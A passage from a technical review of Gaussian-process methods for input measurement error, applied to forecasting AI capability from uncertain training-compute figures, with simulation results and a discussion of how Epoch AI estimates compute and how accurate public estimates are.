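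The sum over i comes from the change in covariance between the forecast and the weighted scores, and the sum over pairs comes from the change in the variance of the weighted scores. A small input error reduces the prediction error if Λ is positive and increases it if Λ is negative. If Λ is zero, it does not determine whether the prediction error rises or falls.

In the one-model example with an exact score and a forecast two length scales away, Λ is 22. An input error of 0.3 should therefore lower the variance by 22 × 0.3² = 2.0, and the exact formula also gives 2.0.

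Rahman and Taskin turned the criterion into a rule for forecasting from evenly spaced inputs. The table below shows how far beyond the last input a forecast must be for the rule to guarantee an improvement, however many inputs there are. It converts their distances to the length scale used here, which is smaller than theirs by a factor of √2.

| Spacing between inputs (length scales) | Distance beyond the last input, no output noise (steps) | Distance with noise variance a quarter of the curve's variance (steps) |
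|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 6.86 | 2.18 |
| 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.29 |
| 1.56 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| 1.63 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 2.12 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The rule doesn't cover spacings below 1.27 length scales. If the length scale is a tenfold increase in compute, five models would have to span more than five orders of magnitude of compute for the rule to apply. Models in real datasets are usually much closer together.

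Input error can still improve predictions at closer spacings, because the rule is sufficient but not necessary. Rahman and Taskin calculated that, with output noise and 25 inputs 0.71 length scales apart, a small input error improved forecasts two and three steps ahead. At a spacing of 2.12 length scales, it improved every prediction they tried, especially when filling a gap in the middle of the data.

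The result also depends on the kernel. The exponential kernel, s² exp(−d/ℓ), curves upwards at every distance above zero. For this kernel, Rahman and Taskin proved that a small input error helps at every new forecast point, provided no two training inputs are the same. For either kernel, the benefit disappears as the errors grow and the variance approaches its prior value.

These results all assume Berkson errors. Averaging a straight line over such errors gives the same straight line, so KALE doesn't correct a slope that classical errors have flattened.

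### When the forecaster has to estimate the kernel

The guarantees also assume that the forecaster knows the kernel settings. The covariances of the scores determine only three quantities (the height and length scale of the averaged kernel, and the total variance of a single score), but the forecaster needs four (s, ℓ, σ_U and σₙ). Cervone and Pillai, and Rahman and Taskin, therefore treated the input error variance as known when they estimated the rest.

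In Cervone and Pillai's simulations, KALE then lost most of its advantage in accuracy, because averaging a squared-exponential kernel gives another squared-exponential kernel, much of which an ordinary GP can learn from the data.

Rahman and Taskin simulated 500 datasets of 25 points for each combination of kernel, spacing and noise. With the squared-exponential kernel, no output noise and a spacing of 0.71 length scales, input error worsened forecasts one and two steps ahead at every error size they tried. Larger errors improved forecasts three steps ahead when the settings were known, but not when they were estimated. At a spacing of 2.12 length scales, forecasts one step ahead still improved, but those further ahead often did not. With output noise, some of the longer forecasts improved at the closer spacings. Estimating the settings can reduce accuracy by more than the input error improves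 it, so a capability forecaster shouldn't count on any improvement.

### Treating the true inputs as unknowns

A fully Bayesian model gives each true input a probability distribution and estimates it together with the curve. Cressie (2011), in *Discussion on "Spatial prediction in the presence of positional error"*, describes how Fanshawe and Diggle extended earlier work on location error in this direction. For classical errors, Zhou and colleagues use the model

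$$y_i = f(X_i)+\varepsilon_i, \qquad W_i = X_i+U_i, \qquad X_i \sim p,$$

where f is a GP and p is the distribution of true inputs in the population. The forecaster fits the model with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws many plausible values of all the unknowns:

1. Start with a guess at each model's true compute.
2. Draw a curve that fits the scores at those inputs.
3. Draw new true inputs that are consistent with the curve, the scores, the recorded figures and the population.
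4. Draw new values for the kernel settings and the population distribution.
5. Record the curve's height at the forecast point, and repeat from step 2 thousands of times.

The interval is the middle 95% of the recorded heights. It doesn't rely on a tangent, so it can be lopsided where the curve bends.

In step 3, the scores help to estimate the true inputs. In the eight-model example, when the recorded figure is 26.5, the true value averages about 26.395, with a standard deviation of 0.29. If the line is known and the model scores 3 points above the line's height at 26.395, some of the excess is probably benchmark noise, but some suggests that the model used more compute than 26.395. The estimate of its true compute rises to 26.60, and the standard deviation falls to 0.16.

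This can correct attenuation because the sampled inputs have both the right spread and the right relationship with the scores. On a straight line with Gaussian inputs, it has the same effect as regression substitution followed by the delta method, so the fitted slope in the eight-model example would average 10 instead of 9.4. On a curve, the Bayesian model makes the same corrections without assuming that the curve is straight over the range of each error.

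Cervone and Pillai sampled the input errors in a similar way, but in Berkson form. When they knew the settings, their method's typical prediction error was up to 28% lower than KALE's. When they estimated the settings, their method's 95% intervals still covered at least 85% of the true values in every case, while KALE's coverage sometimes fell much lower. But for very smooth curves, a poorly chosen prior on the length scale made their method's predictions worse than KALE's.

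The sampling can also fail. If output noise is very small, two models with different scores can't have nearly the same true compute, so the sampler may be unable to swap their order on the compute axis. Cervone and Pillai recommend running several chains from different starting points to check that they agree.

### What the prior has to supply

The correction for attenuation depends on the population distribution p. If the forecaster replaces p with a flat prior on each true input, the distribution of each true value is centred on its recorded figure, as with Berkson errors. In the eight-model example with plenty of data, the slope would stay at about 9.4. Sampling the true inputs can therefore produce almost the same biased forecast as ordinary regression.

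A single Gaussian can also be a poor choice for p, because AI models may fall into clusters, with many small research models and a few very large commercial ones. Zhou and colleagues compared a single Gaussian with a flexible mixture of Gaussians on 500 simulated points with true inputs between −3 and 3. The table below shows the mean squared error of the fitted curve, multiplied by 100.

| Curve | Standard deviation of input error | Ignoring input error | Single Gaussian | Flexible mixture |
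|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy | 0.32 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Wavy | 1 | 14.5 | 20.5 | 7.2 |
| Quadratic | 0.32 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 13.9 | 30.3 | 11.1 |

With large errors, the single Gaussian did worse than ignoring the errors. The smaller error is closer to the capability case, since an error of 0.32 over a range of six units resembles a factor-of-two error in compute over six tenfold steps. At that size, ignoring the errors gave the best fit to the quadratic, which is probably more like a capability trend than the wavy curve is. However, these results measure the fitted curve's accuracy within the range of the data, and a small bias there can become a large one in a distant forecast.

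The prior can also include other knowledge, such as the order of the true inputs. *Gaussian Process for Noisy Inputs with Ordering Constraints* (2015) describes a model for cases where this order is known but the values aren't. For example, a developer might reveal that a new model used more compute than its predecessor without publishing either figure. Suppose outside estimates put the new model at 26.1 and its predecessor at 26.0, each with an independent error of 0.3. Knowing the order raises the expected gap from 0.1 to 0.38, before accounting for the scores or the population.

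A shared error enters the model as one more unknown, B:

$$W_i = X_i + B + E_i,$$

where Eᵢ is the independent error in model i's figure. Cervone and Pillai note that for kernels that depend only on distance, shifting every input by the same amount leaves the probability of the scores unchanged. The scores therefore can't reveal B, and the forecaster's prior for it passes straight into the forecast. With a slope of 10 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for B, an exact forecast input has an extra standard deviation of 1 point, however many models are in the data.

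If the error affects only one developer, the scores contain some information about it, because that developer's models will lie consistently to one side of the trend. But the same pattern would appear if the developer trained its models more efficiently than others, and only the prior can separate the two explanations.

### Redrawing the inputs and refitting

A simpler method is to draw a new compute value for each model around its recorded one, refit the curve, and repeat. The spread of the resulting forecasts seems to show the effect of the compute errors. The method works for Berkson errors in the forecast input, because the plausible true values are centred on the planned compute.

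For classical errors in the training inputs, it adds the noise a second time. The recorded figure is already X + U. Adding a new error U′ of the same size gives X + U + U′, whose error variance is 2σ_U². The average slope becomes

$$\beta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+2\sigma_U^2}.$$

In the eight-model example, redrawing lowers the average slope from 9.4 to 8.9 and nearly doubles the average shortfall at 10^28 FLOP, from 1.9 points to 3.7. The interval is about as wide as the derivative-corrected one, but its centre is further from the true value.

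Drawing from the population-adjusted distribution instead solves only part of the problem. The draws have the right spread, but they are made without using the scores. The random part of each draw is therefore unrelated to the score and flattens the line again, so the slope averages 9.4. Multiple imputation, a standard method that fills in unknown values several times, avoids this by basing the imputed values on both the error-prone input and the outcome, as *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling of Functional Form* describes. With correct draws of this kind, the slope averages 10.

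### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), which Cook and Stefanski introduced in 1994, uses the distortion that redrawing the inputs causes to correct the estimate. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error in Approximately Consistent Methodologies* (2021) divides the method into two steps. The forecaster first adds increasing amounts of error to the inputs and records how the estimate changes, then extrapolates that pattern back to zero error.

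If the added error has variance ζσ_U², the total error variance is (1 + ζ)σ_U². The original data are at ζ = 0, and error-free data would be at ζ = −1. For a straight line, the average slope is

$$\beta(\zeta) = \beta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+(1+\zeta)\sigma_U^2}.$$

The forecaster repeats the simulation many times at each ζ, averages the slopes and fits a curve to the averages. The table below shows the results of this procedure using exact averages at ζ = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, for a true slope of 10 and a compute error of 0.3. It compares the population from the eight-model example with one spread evenly over a single tenfold step.

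| | Eight-model population | One tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| Slope with no added error | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| Slope at ζ = 1 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| Slope at ζ = 2 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Extrapolated to ζ = −1 with a straight line | 9.9 | 5.8 |
| Extrapolated to ζ = −1 with a quadratic | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| Extrapolated to ζ = −1 with the correct formula | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Almost any smooth curve works for the wider range of compute, but for the narrow range even the quadratic recovers less than half of the lost slope. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that the correct form of this curve is known for simple linear regression but would usually have to be estimated in other settings. GP forecasts are one of those other settings, and *Extrapolation Estimation for Nonparametric Regression with Measurement Error* (2021) says that standard SIMEX has been little discussed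 for flexible curves. A forecaster who uses SIMEX to correct for errors in compute has to extrapolate twice, once to higher compute and once to zero error.

SIMEX also depends on the assumed size of the errors. For the population spread over one tenfold step, assuming an error of 0.2 instead of 0.3 gives a slope of 6.3 even with the correct formula. Assuming 0.4 gives 62.5, because almost all of the variation in recorded compute then looks like error. But the errors don't have to be Gaussian. *Nonparametric Simulation Extrapolation for Measurement Error Models* (2021) presents a version that draws the added errors from an observed set. If developers later publish compute figures for some models, the differences from earlier outside estimates could serve as that set.

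Errors shared by every model are a bigger problem for SIMEX. Shifting every compute figure by the same random amount leaves the slope unchanged, and over many simulations the forecasts average out to the original one. SIMEX therefore has no trend to extrapolate and makes no correction, even if every compute figure is too high. It also corrects only the estimate, so the forecaster has to calculate the interval separately.

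## Tests where the truth is known: simulations and instrument data

Researchers need data with a known right answer to check whether an interval contains the truth as often as it should. Most use simulations, in which they choose a curve, add error to the inputs, fit a GP and compare its predictions with the curve. A few use instrument readings that they can check against a separate reference. Intervals that ignore input error often do badly in these tests, and corrections usually help. However, few of the tests measure coverage, and nearly all evaluate predictions within the range of the training data.

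### Coverage when the GP ignores input error

Cervone and Pillai simulated surfaces over two inputs on an 8-by-8 grid. They applied each method to noisy data at 54 randomly chosen grid points to predict the true values at the other 10. They repeated this 100 times for each of 150 combinations of length scale, input error and output noise.

When they supplied the correct settings, averaging the kernel and sampling the unknown inputs both gave 95% coverage in every combination. The 4% coverage mentioned earlier, for intervals that ignored input error, came from a surface with a length scale of about two grid steps and input errors of about one grid step. Averaging the kernel reduced the typical prediction error there by 79%. Input error did less harm on very smooth surfaces, where a misplaced point still has almost the right height, and on very rough ones, where neighbouring points are only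 weakly correlated.

A capability curve would be fairly close to the worst case if its length scale were one tenfold step in compute, its models were half a step apart and the compute errors were 0.3 of a step. But output noise in the worst case was only 1% of the surface's standard deviation, while benchmark noise of 2 points on a curve that varies by 20 points is 10%. The methods differed less when there was more output noise, but intervals that ignored input error still contained the true value too rarely in the worst region when the noise was as large as the surface's variation.

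When Cervone and Pillai estimated the settings from the data, sampling kept better coverage than kriging, but input error explains only part of this difference. Kriging treated the estimated settings as exact, which makes intervals too narrow even with perfect inputs, whereas sampling averaged over plausible settings.

On a straight line, the loss of coverage has a simple formula. *Wasserstein-type Gaussian Process Regressions for Input Measurement Uncertainty* considers an interval around a single observed score that allows only for output noise. With one input, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value with probability

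$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma_n}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2+\beta^2\sigma_x^2}}\right)-1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With a slope of 10 and benchmark noise of 2 points, coverage is 92% for a compute error of 0.1, 72% for 0.3 and 53% for 0.5.

The paper proposes a kernel based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It reports better coverage than standard kernels on simulated data, particle accelerator calibration and the paths of ocean drifters. The kernel may not help much with compute records, because it makes a difference only when some figures are less certain than others. If every figure has the same error distribution, the distance between two inputs equals the distance between their recorded values, so the errors have no effect on the kernel.

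More data doesn't necessarily improve coverage. In *Gaussian Processes with Input Location Error*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2020) studied a GP whose only allowance for input error is a fixed noise term. They proved that if a new point has the same kind of input error as the training points, the average squared prediction error approaches a positive limit, however densely the data fill the range. For a curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, a length scale of one tenfold step and a compute error of 0.3, that limit corresponds to a typical error of 5.6 points. But the GP's interval for the curve shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, so it contains fewer and fewer of the true values. Adding the noise variance, which a forecast of a measured score requires anyway, would stop the interval from shrinking to zero.

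### Derivative-based corrections on simulated curves

McHutchon and Rasmussen scored forecasts by log predictive density, the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the value that occurred. Higher scores are better, and a forecast scores lower if its interval is so narrow that it misses the value or if it is wider than necessary.

On 1,000 new noisy measurements of the nearly square wave described earlier, the standard GP scored 0.419 per measurement and NIGP 0.885, so NIGP gave the actual value about 1.6 times as much density on a typical point. A GP by Kersting and colleagues, which learns from the scatter how the noise varies along the curve, scored 0.740. The training points near one of the steep stretches happened to lie close to the curve, so this GP learned an interval that was too narrow there. NIGP avoids this problem because it calculates the extra noise from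 the slope.

Log density can improve substantially while coverage improves only slightly. In the earlier S-shaped example, a single noise term gave 92% coverage on average. Using the correct noise on the steep and flat parts would raise average coverage by only three percentage points, but it would raise the average log density by 0.36, equal to most of the gain that NIGP achieved on the square wave. The log density would improve mainly because the intervals would be wider where the curve is steep and narrower where it is flat.

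McHutchon and Rasmussen then compared the methods on six curves, including a nearly square wave, with 25 training points between −10 and 10 and input errors with a standard deviation of up to 1. They tested at 1,000 points in the same interval and repeated this with 20 random seeds. NIGP always had a better log density than the standard GP when there was input error, and nearly always did better than Kersting and colleagues' method. Typical prediction errors were similar across the methods for most of the curves, so the correction mostly improved the intervals rather than the predictions.

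They chose curves with varying slopes and avoided nearly straight ones, on which NIGP reduces to a standard GP. Their results are therefore more relevant to a percentage score that levels off than to a capability index that rises steadily with log compute.

In their remaining test, the GP predicted a simulated pendulum's next angle and angular velocity from the current ones. NIGP again had the better log density over 50 repetitions, but it overestimated the input noise. Its average estimates of the standard deviations were 0.33 and 0.80, compared with true values of 0.2 and 0.4. Requiring the input and output noise to be equal improved the first estimate to 0.24 but worsened the second to 0.89. More training data brought the estimates closer to the true values.

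Such a mistake would matter in a capability forecast because the correction depends on the variance of the input error. With a slope of 10, estimating the standard deviation of the compute error at 0.6 instead of 0.3 would raise the added noise variance from 9 to 36.

### Comparisons with sampling the true inputs

Walker's (2024) bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Single- and Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Process Regression Models with Uncertain Inputs*, compared several methods on one difficult curve, which oscillates faster towards the edges of its range. Walker used 100 training points and 100 test points. The inputs came from two signals recorded over time, to which Walker added noise with variances of 0.2 and 0.4. Except where noted in the table below, Walker smoothed the inputs using neighbouring readings before applying the methods.

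The squared error in the table is divided by the variance of the test values, so always predicting their average would score about 1. The log loss compares each forecast with a simple Gaussian fitted to the training scores, and lower values are better.

| Method | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GP, exact inputs | 0.01 | −2.23 |
| Standard GP, noisy inputs | 0.39 | −0.36 |
| Standard GP, smoothed inputs | 0.28 | −0.49 |
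| Girard and Murray-Smith's second-order kernel | 0.27 | −0.29 |
| NIGP | 0.25 | −0.53 |
| Averaged kernel | 0.26 | −0.67 |
| Sampling the true inputs | 0.27 | −0.50 |
| Single best guess for each true input | 2.13 | 216,924 |
| The same, with the noise term lowered gradually | 0.24 | −0.74 |

No correction came close to the accuracy of a GP with exact inputs. Smoothing reduced squared error the most compared with using the noisy inputs, but there is no equivalent method for compute records, because the compute figure for one model is little help in estimating the error in the figure for the next.

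Sampling did no better than the averaged kernel here, unlike in Cervone and Pillai's simulations. Walker's sampling method used a single best estimate of the kernel settings instead of averaging over plausible ones, and ran for only 30 rounds. The results come from one simulated dataset, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. As with the pendulum, NIGP overestimated the input noise and gave intervals that were too wide.

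The enormous log loss came from a method that estimates each true input as a single value. The software moved the inputs until the curve passed through every score, reduced the noise term almost to zero and produced very narrow intervals around wrong predictions. The same could happen to a forecaster who lets software freely adjust the compute figures of eight models. Lowering the noise term in steps, and using held-out data to choose when to stop, prevented this and gave the best scores among the methods without exact inputs. However, a forecaster with only eight models would have little data to hold out.

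Extra information about the inputs also helps less when the outputs are noisy. *Gaussian Process for Noisy Inputs with Ordering Constraints* tested five curves with input errors between 0.2 and 3. With output noise of 0.05, knowing the order of the true inputs consistently gave more accurate predictions than NIGP or a standard GP. But it clearly improved on the standard GP for only three of the five curves when the output noise was 1.

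In classification, too, allowing for input noise improves uncertainty estimates without making predictions much better. Villacampa-Calvo and colleagues tested this on simulated data and several real datasets, including gamma-ray sources that NASA's Fermi telescope had recorded with known measurement errors. Models that allowed for input noise gave the correct categories a higher probability but misclassified about the same share of examples. But when the researchers used the model's uncertainty to choose which examples to label next, the better probabilities led to fewer errors.

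### Temperatures from satellite data

Johnson and colleagues tested eGP on a much larger scale. Their data came from an infrared instrument on the MetOp-A satellite that measures radiation in 8,461 channels. They discarded the noisiest channels and combined the other 4,699 into 50 components, which they used as the GP's inputs. The GP predicted surface temperature, and the reference values came from the weather model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They trained the GP on 5,000 points and tested it on another 1,182,600.

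The predictions were off by about 2°C on average, both with and without the correction, because eGP leaves the predictive mean unchanged. To judge the uncertainty estimates, Johnson and colleagues compared the predicted standard deviation at each point with the size of the error. The average absolute gap between the two fell from 1.92 to 1.20 with the correction, and the average squared gap fell from 7.90 to 4.10. On a map, the corrected standard deviation was also larger where temperature changed sharply from place to place, and many of those regions had large errors.

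This gap is an awkward measure of an interval because a method can do well on it with intervals that are too narrow. Even if the errors are Gaussian and the predicted standard deviation is exactly right, the size of an error differs from it by about 0.54 standard deviations on average. The average gap is smallest when the predicted standard deviation is only two-thirds of the true one, and nominal 95% intervals would then have 81% coverage.

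The result still suggests that the standard intervals were much too narrow. The correction can only increase the standard deviation, and the average increase must have been at least 0.72 to reduce the average gap by that much. If widening the intervals improved a measure that favours narrow ones, the original intervals probably had less than 81% coverage. But the printed formulas for both standard deviations leave out the output noise. If the calculations also left it out, adding the standard GP's noise term might have closed part of the gap without using slopes.

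Johnson and colleagues didn't report coverage, and their test provides little evidence about extrapolation. They drew the training points at random from the same 13 orbits as the test points, all on one day, so most test points probably had close neighbours in the training data. A capability forecaster, by contrast, has data on a few dozen models and wants a prediction for one unlike any of them.

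Cervone and Pillai also used real temperatures from the northern hemisphere in summer 2011. The data give one average for each cell of five degrees of latitude and longitude. Cervone and Pillai treated each average as the exact temperature at an unknown place in the cell, typically about 100 km from its centre. Sampling these places widened some intervals by as much as 0.1, on a scale where most readings were between −1 and 1. The largest differences were in the Arctic, where the cells are closest together. They predicted temperatures only for cells without readings, so they had no true values to check coverage against.

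### Errors of known size and direction

Qureshi, Ogri and colleagues (2025), in *A Taylor Series Approach to Correction of Input Errors*, tested their second-order method on a sine curve with 11 training points and on a surface with two inputs, using 1,000 simulations. They assumed the exact error in each input had become known after training. The average error fell by 17% for the curve, from 1.27 to 1.06, and by 37% for the surface, from 1.94 to 1.23, although the paper lists improvements of 79% and 72%.

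These errors are measured against a GP trained on exact inputs, not against the true curve or surface, and the study didn't measure coverage. The method's main advantage is speed. For the curve, updating the predictions took about 0.00002 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for a full GP calculation.

The surface test is one of the few with a shared error: every training point was off by the same 0.1 in one coordinate. A known shift like this is easy to correct even without derivatives. The squared-exponential kernel depends only on distances, so the whole fitted surface moves by 0.1, and moving the forecast point by the same amount gives exactly the right answer. Forecasters rarely know the size and direction of a shared error in compute figures, so Qureshi and colleagues' result doesn't show how well an interval would allow for such an error.

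### Forecasts beyond the data

No published study seems to have measured the coverage of uncertain-input GPs outside the range of the training data. Rahman and Taskin forecast up to three steps beyond their simulated data, but they studied prediction error rather than coverage.

Cervone and Pillai give a smaller example, in which a GP with a squared-exponential kernel predicts one step beyond five points spaced 1.4 length scales apart. They report only the average squared error. By their formulas, the five points reduce the variance at the forecast point only from 1 to 0.85 when the inputs are exact, because the forecast has almost returned to the prior mean. If the inputs have errors as large as a length scale, a GP that ignores these errors has an average squared error of 0.82. Such a test can be misleading, since the standard interval would pass a coverage test only because the forecast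 makes so little use of the data.

A forecast with a linear trend depends much more on the training inputs. The table below again uses the eight models with recorded log compute from 23 to 26.5, a slope of 10 and benchmark noise of 2 points. All the compute errors are Berkson errors, so they do not attenuate the slope. Each compute figure has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and in half of the cases the two newest models also share an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The corrected interval allows only for the independent errors.

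| Forecast at | Errors in compute | Coverage, standard interval | Coverage, corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.75, the middle of the data | Independent | 72% | 95% |
| 24.75, the middle of the data | Independent and shared | 56% | 84% |
| 28 | Independent | 72% | 95% |
| 28 | Independent and shared | 45% | 71% |

Most published tests resemble the first row, with independent errors and forecasts within the data. They all show that ignoring input error can make intervals much too narrow under these conditions, and that a correction helps most when the error is large compared with the output noise. None of them combines few training points, an unknown shared error and a forecast far beyond the data, as the last row does. Even that row is optimistic, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the true slope, the benchmark noise and the size of the independent errors.

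## Records: how large the errors in compute figures are

A compute figure from the developer may be almost exact, while one that outsiders estimated from news reports can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Outsiders also tend to make the same assumptions about many models, so one wrong assumption can bias all of those estimates in the same direction.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

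When a developer doesn't publish a total, Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, estimates one. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. Epoch AI prefers to count the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more, so

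$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, counting repeats. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number it uses.

The formula works well if the developer has published N and D. For the original transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP. With the reported 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 0.14 higher on the log scale. Almost all of the difference comes from lookup tables that contain 62 million parameters but need hardly any arithmetic.

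The second method starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{number of chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}.$$

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large training runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI said that the largest version took roughly 2,500 days of work by a V100, a type of Nvidia chip, but gave neither the number format nor the utilisation. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is 125 trillion operations a second, and a utilisation of 0.3:

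$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times (125\times 10^{12}) \times 0.3 = 8.1\times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

If utilisation was 0.5 instead, the total would be 0.22 higher on the log scale. A 10% error in the chip-days would change it by only about 0.04. The number format could matter much more, because chips calculate more slowly with longer numbers. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained on the same type of chip, Epoch AI says uncertainty about the format and the chip's special matrix circuits could change the total by a factor of four, or 0.60 on the log scale.

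If the same factor applies to ImageGPT and there is a 10% chance that Epoch AI assumed the wrong number format, the format contributes a standard deviation of 0.18. Utilisation contributes about 0.07 if 0.3 to 0.5 is a 90% range. The format therefore contributes most of the error, even though Epoch AI probably guessed it correctly.

If too little is known about either the design or the hardware, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits S-shaped curves to the scores of models with known compute, then finds the compute at which those curves match the new model's scores. This method overestimates the compute of an unusually efficient model. If a developer gets the same performance from a third of the usual compute, the estimate is about three times too high. Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency.

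Compute figures estimated from benchmark scores are useless for fitting a curve of scores against compute. The points would lie close to the curve used to estimate them and make the fit look more precise than it is. Epoch AI says that such analyses should exclude these figures, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each record one of three grades, each with a 90% range for the true value. If the errors are Gaussian on the log scale, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way. For a factor of three, the standard deviation is therefore

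$$\frac{\log_{10} 3}{1.645} = \frac{0.477}{1.645} = 0.29.$$

The last column below converts the errors into points using the slope from the earlier examples, 10 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Grade | 90% range, either way | Standard deviation in log compute | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 0.29 | 2.9 points |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 0.61 | 6.1 points |
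| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 0.91 | 9.1 points |

The error of 0.3 in the earlier examples is about right for compute estimates graded Confident, the best grade under Epoch AI's criteria. An estimate is Confident if utilisation is its only assumed input. The estimate for MedBERT is graded Likely. The one for GPT-4 is Speculative because its training time and hardware are estimated from second-hand reports.

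The grades are too coarse to use as error variances without some checking. A total that the developer reported directly gets the same grade as an estimate based on an assumed utilisation, although the reported total should have a much smaller error. Each grade also describes whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain, so a model with well-documented compute can get a low grade because its dataset size is uncertain.

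The grades also indicate how far the true value may lie from the recorded one, which fits Berkson error if the analyst took into account how much compute similar models use. Otherwise the errors are closer to classical, and a standard deviation of 0.61 would cause considerable attenuation.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Outsiders can rarely check their compute estimates against a developer's own statements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made such a check possible in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP and that public estimates had typically been too high. 机器之心 notes that California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold in their AI laws, which helps explain why Anthropic chose that number.

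One of the estimates that Anthropic's statement contradicts is by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models began with a training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a discussion of the statement in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he considered what would have to change if the true figure was a quarter of his guess. The table shows the old and new assumptions.

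| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Hardware, in Nvidia H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |

Putting the first two rows into 6ND gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP for the earlier guess and 7.3 × 10^25 for the revised one. The difference is 0.62 on the log scale, about one standard deviation for a Likely estimate. The hardware figures also imply a fall to about a quarter, since the revised guess has half as many chips running at half the speed. Nesov had inferred the number of parameters partly from Anthropic's profit on customers' use of the models, which required a further assumption about how efficiently the chips run.

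Readers disagree about which models Anthropic meant. The forum user backslashN took the statement to cover most of its frontier models and worried that it undermined international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replied that Anthropic had referred to most of the models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier", so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thought that Opus 5.5 probably had too. Nesov's reading fits the wording better, because several smaller Claude models came out in 2026 and could make up most of that year's releases. A forecaster therefore can't safely assume that Fable used less than 10^26 FLOP, and models like Fable affect an extrapolation most.

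When the statement does cover a model, its ceiling of 10^26 FLOP can lower and narrow the compute estimate. Suppose an outsider estimates 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with a Likely grade. Ruling out everything above the ceiling reduces the mean on the log scale from 26.48 to 25.65 (about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP) and the standard deviation from 0.61 to 0.29. The remaining distribution is lopsided and peaks at the ceiling, so a Gaussian input error would describe it poorly.

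### Why the errors are shared

If the errors in public estimates were independent and equally likely to be high or low, nine or more estimates in a set of ten would be too high only about 1% of the time. Anthropic doesn't give a count, but its use of "typically" suggests that most of the errors had the same sign.

Independent classical errors could produce a similar pattern, because they tend to make the largest recorded figures overestimates. In the population from the eight-model example, an independent error of 0.61 would make a figure two orders of magnitude above the average too high by 0.42, or a factor of 2.6. Such errors could explain some of the overestimation of large Claude models.

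Nesov's revisions are better evidence of shared error because they changed assumptions that apply to more than one model. Nesov also lowered a forecast for an initial frontier training run in 2027 from 6 × 10^27 FLOP with 8-bit numbers to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, the same factor of four as for Opus.

On the log scale, the hardware formula becomes a sum, which makes it easier to separate shared from independent errors:

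$$\log C = \log(\text{chip-time}) + \log(\text{peak speed}) + \log(\text{utilisation}).$$

Suppose an analyst estimates the chip-time of each model separately, with an error of 0.20, but assumes the same number format and utilisation for all of a developer's models. If those two assumptions have errors of 0.18 and 0.07, the variance of one figure is 0.04 + 0.032 + 0.005 = 0.077, and the covariance between two figures is 0.037. The error in each figure has a standard deviation of 0.28, close to the Confident grade, but nearly half of its variance is shared. With a hundred models from that developer, the average compute figure would still have an error of about 0.19.

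Outsiders can also misjudge training compute when they infer it from company spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $2 per hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, $10 billion would buy about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, seventy times Anthropic's ceiling. Developers also spend compute on experiments and on serving customers, so an analyst who assumes that a fixed share goes to the largest training run could overestimate the training compute of every recent model.

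### What counts as training compute

Even a developer with complete records has to decide which stages of training to count. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further, including with reinforcement learning, to improve its reasoning and other behaviour. In an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI says that pretraining made up 90–99% of total training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. At that time, leaving out the later stages lowered the logarithm of the total by less than 0.05.

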